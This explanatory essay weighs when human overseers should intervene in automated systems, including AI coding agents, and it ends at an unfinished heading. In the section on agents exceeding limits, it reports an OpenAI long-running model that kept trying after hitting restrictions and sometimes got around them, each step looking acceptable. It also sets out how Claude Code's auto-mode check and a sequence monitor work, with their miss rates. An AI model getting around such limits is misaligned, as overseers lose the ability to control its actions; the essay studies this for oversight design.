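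The alert made people less likely to call for help whether a car was stuck or just waiting, and it did not make them better at telling the two apart. Its value therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 cars make long stops in a day, and ten of them are stuck. Without the alert, the supervisor calls for help for nine of the stuck cars and 36 of the 90 waiting cars. With it, she calls for seven of the stuck cars and 18 of the waiting ones. The alert prevents 18 unnecessary calls but leaves two more stuck cars without help, so it is worth having only if leaving one stuck car without help does less harm than nine unnecessary calls.

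Participants told the two kinds of stop apart much better with explicit requests for help. They helped 92% of the time when a car asked and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car confirm when it is working as expected and send nothing when it is unsure. That would help if the car can recognise its own difficulty, but a car that mistakes a blocked road for ordinary congestion would send a reassuring message, and the supervisor would probably wait longer than without it.

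### The air traffic controllers' dilemma

Calling for help only when a car seems stuck is a form of management by exception, in which a person acts only when something is flagged or judged to be going wrong. The idea dates back to at least 1911, when the management theorist Frederick Taylor recommended that an assistant go through a manager's reports first and point out anything unusually good or bad.

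In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed something similar for air traffic control. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods brought together four controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher to try out the proposal on paper. The group had a rulebook for the future system, a drawing of its radar screen and a series of incidents to resolve.

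In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio as two streams of traffic were about to cross. Its altitude reports had also stopped, just after the crew announced a climb. The group could not agree on how high it was or where it would go. One controller expected it to land at the nearest suitable airport, while another thought it would continue to its destination and circle there. They then considered ways to protect the other aircraft, starting with the most forceful.

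| Proposal | The group's objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart | A controller would suddenly have too many aircraft to handle, and the spacing might be twice what was needed |
| Let the pilots keep control but make them announce each manoeuvre first | The messages would distract a controller who was already dealing with an emergency |
| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them would do, and the two groups might end up closer together |
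| Warn the incoming pilots about the silent aircraft | The warning would mean little, because nobody knew what that aircraft would do |

The controllers were responsible for handling exceptions, but they talked themselves out of handling this one. One controller, who had run out of options, asked whether they had to do anything at all. Another pointed out that the incoming pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own collision-avoidance displays.

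The controllers had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each. If they intervened early, they would not yet know which aircraft were in danger, so they would have to control many of them. That would slow traffic, overload the controllers and annoy pilots who saw no reason for it. If they waited, they would know which few aircraft to direct, but would have very little time to give those pilots detailed instructions.

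Dekker and Woods's distinction between an anomaly and an exception helps explain why the controllers could not wait for the facts. The radio failure was plainly an anomaly, but it would become an exception only if the pilots were failing to handle it or were likely to fail later. Controllers judge this partly by watching the pilots try, and by the time the pilots have failed, it may be too late for the controllers to help.

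Even with an automatic alarm, people can step in too early or too late. Suppose an alarm sounds three minutes before two aircraft are due to come too close. On a quiet day, the controller needs one minute to understand the problem and fix it, so the alarm is two minutes early and the pilots might have solved it themselves. In heavy traffic she needs five minutes, so the alarm is two minutes late. Setting it to sound five minutes ahead would help on busy days but produce more needless alarms on quiet ones.

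Experience may not teach controllers when to step in either. Practitioners told Dekker and Woods that after a late intervention, people often think "that was close" and start stepping in earlier. The judges who detained more low-risk defendants after a visible failure reacted similarly. But when controllers step in early, they can't find out whether they needed to, so they may gradually relax until the next close call.

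Dekker and Woods recommend that automation show how much it is compensating to stay on target, instead of sounding an alarm when it no longer can. Suppose scale is building up inside the dairy's heater, and an automatic controller opens the steam valve further each hour to compensate. The milk stays at 75°C while the valve goes from half open to fully open, then begins to cool. A temperature alarm would sound only at the end, but a display of the valve position would have shown the problem hours earlier. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automatic control can camouflage a fault by correcting for it until the fault is beyond control.

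The study was exploratory, with only six participants, and it cannot show how often controllers would face such a dilemma. The participants had no time limit and worked from still pictures, so they could discuss more options than a working controller but couldn't see how a situation developed. They were also new to the rules. Dekker and Woods argue that training would help only slightly, because more experience does not give controllers early evidence or extra time. That seems right for incidents like this one, although practised controllers might recognise more of them early.

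### Losing the skill to step in

Even a supervisor who picks the right moment to step in may no longer have the skill to make the correction. Bainbridge explains that an experienced process operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target, much like the operator at the paint gauge. The sense of how much to adjust and when fades without practice, so an expert who has only monitored for years may perform like a beginner.

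An out-of-practice operator also finds it harder to work out what is wrong. If a reading swings after she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her correction was too large. She has to take over just when the plant is behaving unusually, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

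Practice alone is not enough, because an operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Even a skilled operator has no time to do this if she must take over within seconds. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant if such a response is impossible and the harm from a failure would be unacceptable.

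Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

She argues mainly from earlier studies and industrial experience. More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

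The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 points. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the patients could account for some or all of the drop. It also lasted only a few months, too short to show whether the effect grows or fades once doctors practise without the software. If the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost some skill, or they may have searched less carefully because they expected help. Lost skill would call for retraining, but less careful searching might pass sooner.

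Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The plant will probably perform slightly worse then, but this is another local loss that may be worth accepting. Suppose an hour of manual control each week loses £200 of product, or £10,400 a year, and a fault forces the operator to take over once a year on average. A practised operator prevents a shutdown 90% of the time and an unpractised one 60% of the time, and each shutdown costs £200,000. The practice then prevents an average of £60,000 a year in shutdown losses. If such a fault came only once in ten years, that figure would be £6,000, which is less than the practice costs, and the plant would do better to find a cheaper way to practise.

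A simple simulator can teach operators the basic behaviour of a plant, but they need a much more realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that its designers have not thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than responses to particular failures. She considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions did not cover a problem.

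## How do people supervise AI agents that work for long stretches?

The plant operators Bainbridge described watched a process for hours and had to be ready to take over within minutes. People who use AI agents are now in a similar position. An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by running a program or sending a message. A coding agent uses tools to write and change software. Each use of a tool is called a tool call, and one request can lead to hundreds.

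A person can supervise a coding agent in two main ways. She can approve each action before the agent takes it, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Or she can let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, which is closer to level 7. Approval gives her a chance to stop every mistake, but the agent has to wait for her at every step. If she lets it run, she can do other work, but she may notice a mistake only after the agent has built on it.

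### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study runs to early 2026, and its data on experience come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

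More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

Experienced users can both approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often than new users. Someone who approves each action individually can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Suppose that over 100 turns, a new user refuses six actions and interrupts five times, while an experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts nine times. The experienced user interrupts more but makes fewer corrections in total, nine compared with 11. The published interruption rate seems to leave out refusals, so we can't tell from it who corrects the agent more overall.

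People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The agent also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic used its own model to classify these events. It also cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

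The study did not compare how well tasks turned out for new and experienced users, so these figures describe only a change in habit. New users had to approve each action by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also have taken on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave them out of the experienced group.

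Among Anthropic's own staff, the study found that the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This does not show that intervening less made the agent more successful. The company released new models during those months, so people may have intervened less because the agent had improved.

### How closely do people read the prompts?

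Approving each action protects users only if they read what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfectly careful reader would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% of the commands were bad.

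In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. But the testers were working in an artificial environment, and a developer guarding her own company's database might read commands more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in people letting its agent run for longer.

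The company's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. If, for example, the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones, making the rate higher with the automatic check.

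The automatic check, called auto mode, uses an AI model to allow or block each action. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In its earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The check's fast first stage, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the unwanted actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. In a session with 1,000 ordinary actions, that would mean 85 needless blocks instead of four. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

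In the same post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who already reads every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an update on 22 October 2026, it announced that automatic checking would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Many users will therefore start with the agent running without ever having chosen between approving its actions and interrupting it.

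People are more critical when the agent asks about something larger than a single command. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans and 3% of its permission requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they judge them well, because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found a similar preference in posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw. When they described its work as useful, they had set limits before it started or reviewed the outcome afterwards. They objected to being asked again about a step they had already approved, or being asked in a place where they could not answer, but not to giving approval itself.

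### Reviewing the finished work

Software companies already check finished work through pull requests, in which a developer proposes a change and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. Coding agents can produce changes faster than people can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

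| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, the number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, but the number without one roughly quadrupled.

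In a study by He and colleagues, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the reversal rate wouldn't reflect undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

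Other developers, in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), also said that writing code with AI increased the burden of review and could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Most survey respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests, including low-effort ones from newcomers.

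A better record of an agent's work may help people supervise it. In an experiment reported in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw the finished work as a workflow recalled 94% of the agent's major steps, compared with 78% for those who saw a chat. Remembering the steps helps a reviewer find errors but does not guarantee that they will.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that better review after an agent finishes is not enough. Sixteen people used both an ordinary spreadsheet agent and one that let them inspect and change each step. With the step-by-step agent, they found errors that a later review would have missed. This is evidence against letting an agent run without intervening, although the study was small. The result may differ from those on permission prompts because spreadsheet steps involve assumptions the user understands, while a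 prompt often shows only a technical command.

### Does it matter when someone steps in?

Several experiments in 2026 measured how stepping in during a task affects the final result, though in most of them the supervisor was software. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The model ranked a failing case as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time.

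Even so, the interventions often made the agents perform worse. On questions that required several steps of research, they cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% and did not help any of the others. On simulated household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, the best method raised one agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Intervention changes the success rate by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the share of runs that would fail without help, *r* is the share of those runs that intervention rescues, and *d* is the share of runs that would otherwise succeed but that it spoils. In a pilot on the household tasks, *p* was about 0.89, *r* was 0.12 and *d* was 0.56, for a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, with the same *r* and *d*, intervention would have lowered its success rate by 22 percentage points.

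Nearly all the harm on the research questions came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent was often already on course to succeed. In one comparison, an agent succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% when the model could intervene at any step, and 53% when it could intervene only after the fifth step. The last two figures are too close to show whether waiting helped, but waiting did not make intervention better than leaving the agent alone.

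Vasudev and colleagues also considered running the agent twice and choosing the better result. With perfect judgement, this would raise success by about 7 to 11 points, compared with about 4 to 8 for stepping in only on runs that would otherwise fail. Real judgement is imperfect, so both gains would be smaller. Running the agent twice also takes about twice as much computing and makes sense only if a failed run does no damage.

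The interventions in that study told the agent little about what to do instead, and a reviewer who can supply a better action may do more good. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this with customer-service agents in a simulated shop. Each time an agent proposed a tool call, they randomly decided whether a second AI model would review it. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information. This randomization let them estimate how each review affected the success of the whole task.

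The effect of review depended on the action. With GPT-5 nano, a small model, review helped when the agent proposed to cancel an order or change an item, but the result for payment changes was unclear. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped. A supervisor who looked only at the average might have stopped reviewing read-only calls altogether.

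In a second set of tasks on a simulated phone, Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effect of review for 49 groups of actions. Even if review had no effect, two or three of the 49 would probably seem to show one by chance, so they recommend using the estimates to choose which actions to test in a new trial. They also note that more capable agents might respond differently.

People may also interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested this by giving agents new instructions 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through web tasks. Large models did best when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse their earlier work, while smaller models did best when it came early.

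Robots show a less regular pattern. In *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026), one robot system's success rate fell from 64.4% to 48.8% as the destination was changed later in the task. When the object to be handled was changed, most systems almost always failed, however early the change came.

None of these experiments varied when a human supervisor corrected an agent's mistake. They give supervisors reason to doubt that earlier correction is always better, but they do not show how long to wait.

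### Can a tolerated mistake teach an agent anything?

Developers normally stop training an AI model before releasing it, so the chance to learn is usually not a good reason to tolerate a deployed agent's mistakes. If a coding agent wastes ten minutes on the wrong test command today, the same model can make the same mistake tomorrow.

The user could record the lesson outside the model by putting the correct command in a notes file that the agent reads at the start of each session. If this takes her one minute and saves ten minutes in each of 20 later sessions, it is clearly worthwhile. But she can write the same note even if she stops the mistake in its first minute. Letting it continue tells her more only if she is unsure that it is a mistake, for example when the agent chooses an unfamiliar method that might be better.

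Users may learn too. In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching about twice the earlier level after nine months. Some of this gain may have come from developers learning which tasks to delegate and when to step in. But the models also improved over the same period, and productive developers use AI more, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of experience.

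Tolerating an error can still save a supervisor time within a single task. Suppose an agent misreads part of a program, and an automatic test will expose the error in four minutes. Interrupting the agent would take the supervisor three minutes. If she waits, the agent fixes the error on its own 80% of the time, and she spends ten minutes repairing it the other 20%. Waiting therefore takes an average of two minutes of her time, so she should wait. If the agent fixed such errors only half the time, waiting would take her five minutes on average, and she should interrupt.

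*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that can allow an action, send the agent back with advice, or pause it and ask a person. The monitor's training labels reflect whether there was a concrete reason to think stepping in would help, including whether the agent could recover on its own.

This calculation assumes that the supervisor can undo the error. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls made through its public programming interface took irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If that rate applied independently to every call, a run of 200 calls would have an 80% chance of including at least one irreversible action. These actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the risk would be much lower in some runs and higher in others.

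### When each step looks acceptable

In 2026, AI companies reported several incidents in which agents went beyond the limits people had set. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, so OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

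According to the account, each step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something no one would have approved. A supervisor may therefore miss the problem by approving each step separately, or act too late by waiting for an obviously bad one.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs. The model learned from deployment only because people recorded its failures and trained it again. OpenAI also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user if it detects signs that the model is getting around a limit. If the alarm was false, the user can let the work continue.

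To test the changes, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited internal access to the model and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI did not publish a detection rate. It chose the test situations from failures it already knew about, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since adjusted it to interrupt less often. As with auto mode, each adjustment trades off false alarms against missed problems.

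In August, OpenAI extended its precautions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI assessed each workload before letting it resume, and kept a significant number paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

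## How can an overseer decide when to step in?

An overseer who tunes an agent's monitor or vetoes an ambulance dispatch has to weigh the harm of a needless interruption against the harm of a missed fault, and the two can be compared using a short formula.

Let *q* be the chance that the overseer's alternative is better than the software's decision, *G* the gain if it is, and *B* the loss if it is not. Stepping in also has a direct cost, *c*, such as the overseer's time. It may lose some future value, *L*, by disturbing a system that is settling or learning. The overseer should step in when

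*qG* − (1 − *q*)*B* > *c* + *L*

Suppose a dispatcher is 70% sure that the nearer crew is the better choice, *G* and *B* are both 10, and *c* is 1. The left side is 7 − 3 = 4. If the scheduler is still reassigning crews after a crash and a veto would make it start again, *L* might be 5, which makes the right side 6, and she should leave the decision alone. If the scheduler has finished, *L* might be 1, which makes the right side 2, and she should step in.

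Solving for *q* gives the confidence she needs, which is (*B* + *c* + *L*)/(*G* + *B*). That is 80% when *L* is 5 and 60% when *L* is 1. If *G* were 30 instead of 10, she would need only 40% with *L* at 5, so an override can be worth making even when it will probably turn out worse.

### How often is the overseer right?

*q* should be the overseer's accuracy when she and the software disagree, because those are the only cases in which she considers an override. Suppose there are two possible choices, the software is right 90% of the time, she is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. She is right and the software wrong in 0.75 × 0.1 = 7.5% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%. When they disagree, she is therefore right only a quarter of the time. To reach the 60% she needs when *L* is 1, she would have to be right in about 93% of all cases.

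She can beat those odds when she has information that the software lacks, such as a road closure. An organisation should therefore estimate *q* separately for each reason people give for overriding. People's general confidence is a poor substitute for these estimates, since most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode and presumably few of them expected to.

### What would stepping in disturb?

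*L* is usually harder to estimate than *q* because the loss comes later and often nobody sees it. In many cases *L* is close to zero, for example when the software has a frozen policy and has finished settling. If the system is still settling, *L* depends on how long the system takes to recover. If a veto sends the scheduler back to the start for 20 seconds while six crews wait for orders, the loss is two minutes of crew time.

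For a learning system, *L* includes the value of the information lost when the overseer vetoes a trial and the harm from any wrong lesson the correction teaches. *L* is roughly proportional to the number of later decisions that would use the information. If nobody knows whether that number is 10 or 1,000, the estimate of *L* could be off by a factor of 100. *L* can be negative, because some corrections teach the system something useful.

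*L* is easy to underestimate when a decision repeats. In the parcel example, putting off the evening trial by one parcel saves 0.1 of a success, but the trial still loses that 0.1 when it finally runs, and the delay loses another 1/30. *L* is therefore about 0.13, so the veto does more harm than good. Counting only the 1/30 would make the veto look worthwhile.

A dispatcher cannot work any of this out in a few seconds. Engineers could estimate *L* in advance for each kind of decision and have the screen label the scheduler's choice as final, provisional or a trial.

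### When to wait for more information

An overseer can also wait before deciding. When *L* is 1, stepping in now gains 4 − 2 = 2 on average. Suppose that in a minute the dispatcher will know for certain which crew is better. She would then step in only in the 70% of cases where she is right, gaining 10 − 2 = 8 each time, or 5.6 on average. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 5.6 − 2 = 3.6.

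Waiting can also reduce *L*, since a swarm or a scheduler may be easier to redirect once it has settled. But if it has already settled and no new information is coming, waiting only adds delay.

Every waiting period needs a deadline. If a patient must have an ambulance within twelve minutes and the nearer crew needs five, the dispatcher can wait at most seven minutes, minus the time she needs to understand the problem and brief the crew. The deadline has to be earlier when she is busy, as in air traffic control.

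### Fixed limits for severe harm

The formula is unreliable when one of the possible outcomes is a disaster. Suppose a disaster would equal a loss of 20,000 points, and the overseer thinks letting a certain action stand has a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. The expected loss is 2 points. If stepping in loses 3 points in total, she should let the action stand. But if the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 20 points, and she should step in every time.

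She would need a long time to learn the difference from experience. Even if the chance of a disaster were one in 1,000 per action, she would have a 61% chance of seeing 500 actions without one. To be 95% confident that the chance is below one in 10,000, she would need to see about 30,000 actions without a disaster.

The argument for tolerance also depends on being able to recover from a mistake. In their survey of self-improving robots, Luo and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's earlier software does not repair an object it has damaged. Later decisions also cannot make up for a death.

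In such cases, an organisation should set fixed limits in advance. An ambulance service might decide that a patient in cardiac arrest always gets the nearest crew, and that no trial may push an urgent response time past twelve minutes. Within those limits, the scheduler could test new bridges and protect coverage without anyone's approval. The limits would sometimes block a good decision, but nobody would have to estimate a tiny probability while a patient waits.

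A limit needs a margin, because stopping takes time. If a robot needs half a metre to stop, a limit at the edge of a platform won't keep it from going over. The limit should also depend on something that people or sensors can measure before the harm occurs. For example, a rule against sending a crew that will arrive too late is only as reliable as the estimate of the travel time.

### Controlling the whole instead of each part

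Organic computing, which took its name from a German workshop in 2002, aims to give technical systems lifelike abilities such as repairing and reorganising themselves. *Towards a generic observer/controller architecture for organic computing* (Richter, Mnif and colleagues, 2006) argued that designers cannot specify in advance what every component should do in every situation. It proposed leaving the components some freedom while keeping a way to respond when the whole system behaves unexpectedly.

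In the observer/controller design, the components do the work and adjust to one another. An observer measures the system's state and summarizes it in a few figures. A controller compares those figures with the user's goal and influences the components if the system is moving away from that goal. Without the observer and controller, the components can keep working, but they lose some of their ability to adapt.

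*Creating Collaboration Patterns in Multi-Agent Systems with Generic Observer/Controller Architectures* (Cakar, Hähner and Müller-Schloer, 2008) shows why self-organisation may need control. In its simulation of an intersection without traffic lights, each car tried to cross as soon as possible and overtook any car in its way. Every car worked as designed, but cars from the two directions blocked each other in the middle, in the worst cases for the whole simulation.

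The researchers then gave priority to the cars that had waited longest. In one version, each car had its own observer and controller and could see only the cars next to it. In another, a central controller added up the waiting times in each direction and stopped the cars about to enter from the direction with the lower total. The researchers judged success by how many cars got through, because stopping briefly delays a car but may help the group.

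These controllers made decisions at every step, so the simulation does not test whether a controller should hold back. A controller can also act less directly. In a robot-swarm study that Cakar and colleagues review, the controller prevented unwanted clusters by changing the robots' surroundings instead of commanding the robots.

Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017), in *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, describe the aim of organic computing as returning quickly to a "corridor" of acceptable performance after a disturbance. They do not claim that organic computing systems perform better than conventional ones in normal conditions. They consider neither full nor zero autonomy desirable, and want the user to keep ultimate control without making the detailed decisions.

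The corridor works a little like the limits on a control chart, in that one odd decision does not justify stepping in if the system as a whole stays inside. Its width affects the rate of false alarms. If engineers set the limits at the highest and lowest of 20 normal readings, the next reading has about a 10% chance of falling outside even if nothing has changed. With 1,000 readings, the chance falls to 0.2%.

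*Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) tested the design on a simulated neighbourhood. Software agents managed its wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and homes, and worked out together how to use as much local power as possible. From step 20, a compromised agent introduced false power values, and the quality of the group's solutions moved outside its normal range. The controller began to act at step 36 by excluding that agent, and the quality returned to normal.

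A central controller did this by sending every agent a new communication network that left out the compromised one. A decentralised controller alerted its neighbours, which alerted theirs. Both restored solution quality, but the decentralised version sometimes pushed the number of messages above its normal range, which could be a problem where bandwidth is limited.

The attack did not noticeably change how long the agents took to reach a solution or how many messages they exchanged, so an observer that measured only those two things would have missed it. The same researchers had earlier found that no arrangement of observers could reliably detect the attacks without reading the messages, which privacy rules may restrict.

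Frost and Nieße's results support removing a clearly faulty component. They don't show whether acting at step 25 would have been better, because the study compared different controllers but not different waiting times.

An ambulance service could use a corridor for its overall response times, but it would still need fixed limits for individual patients, because the city's average could stay well inside the corridor while one patient waits half an hour.

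### Choosing how much to change

The overseer also has to choose how to intervene. Herrmann proposes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much mental effort they require. The table pairs his examples with possible equivalents for the dispatcher.

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | The dispatcher's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects a decision for now | Pausing automatic parking while children pass | Holding an assignment until a crew leaves the hospital |
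| 2 | Takes over for a while or changes one decision | Driving by hand past a construction site | Sending the north crew instead |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Slowing a self-driving car in a scenic area | Marking a road as closed for this call |
| 4 | Makes a temporary change to see what happens | Having a route planner avoid a road to see whether trips get faster | Changing the bridge's travel time to see which crew the scheduler picks |
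| 5 | Changes how the system will act for a future period or type of case | Reducing garden watering for several days | Keeping a crew near the stadium on Saturday |
| 6 | Changes several connected processes and allows for side effects | Delaying several household appliances until the sun is out | Postponing routine transfers across the city during a major incident |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, and he has not tested them in experiments. The levels are ordered by effort, so the overseer can't use the order to judge how much an intervention will disturb the system. A pause takes little thought, but it could do a lot of harm to a system that is halfway through settling. To estimate *L*, the dispatcher needs to know how many other decisions the change will affect.

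All six levels are temporary, so nobody has to remember to undo the change. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant because it reacts to cars joining the motorway just ahead, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann suggests a button that suspends the assistant for a set time and signals when it is active again.

He also warns against relying on an emergency stop alone. Restarting a system can be slow and expensive, so people let a bad process continue or find a way around it instead of pressing the button. A difficult restart makes *c* large in the formula, which makes it reasonable to tolerate more bad decisions. Adding a quick, inexpensive way to pause or correct the system would let people step in sooner.

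When the reason for an override applies to many cases, changing the goal is usually better than overriding each action. Suppose a dispatcher thinks that patients with chest pain wait too long, and the service gets 40 such calls a month. If each override takes one unit of effort, correcting them all takes 40 units a month, while changing the scheduler's target for chest pain might take 15 units once. The scheduler could then balance the new target against coverage of the rest of the city, which the dispatcher cannot easily do one call at a time.

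A bad goal, however, would do harm on all 40 calls, and a new goal can make the system start settling or learning again. Making the change temporary at first limits both risks. If a patient is in danger now, the dispatcher should override the decision and deal with the goal later.

### Testing whether overrides help

Engineers can test a new target by replaying last month's calls in a simulation. This puts no patients at risk and doesn't disturb the live scheduler, but the simulation may leave out whatever would make the new target fail.

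The next step could be a trial on a small share of real calls. Suppose a service gets 1,000 similar calls a month and applies a new rule to a random 50 of them. If the rule lowers the share of ambulances that arrive on time from 70% to 60%, about five more ambulances arrive late that month, instead of the 100 if the rule applied to every call. But small trials are slow. With 50 calls, the difference between the two groups typically varies by about 7 percentage points through chance, which could easily hide the 10-point drop. After four months, the chance variation falls to about 3.5 points.

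Organisations also need to review what their overseers do. Herrmann recommends recording interventions and their effects, having employees note their reasons, and discussing the results in teams. Suppose reviewers judge that 45 of 50 overrides for closed roads improved the outcome, compared with 20 of 50 made because a trip "seemed too long". If dispatchers should override only when the chance of improving the outcome is at least 60%, they should keep overriding for closed roads but stop most overrides for trips that seem too long.

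Reviewers should look at accepted decisions as well as overrides. If they study only the overrides, they will find the needless ones but miss the bad decisions that overseers accepted.

When the possible harm is small, an organisation can also let the software's choice stand in a random tenth of the cases that people try to override, as the parcel company could with vetoed trials. The difference in average results between those cases and the other nine tenths is an estimate of *qG* − (1 − *q*)*B*, so nobody has to estimate *q*. The overseers should know about this, and it should never apply to a decision that crosses a fixed limit.

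This comparison still leaves out most of *L*, because the same software makes the later decisions for both groups. To measure *L*, the organisation would have to allow overrides at some randomly chosen sites and not at others, and follow the results for months. Each site would also need its own copy of any learning system, because an override at one site could change decisions at every site that shared its copy.

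### What Article 14 requires

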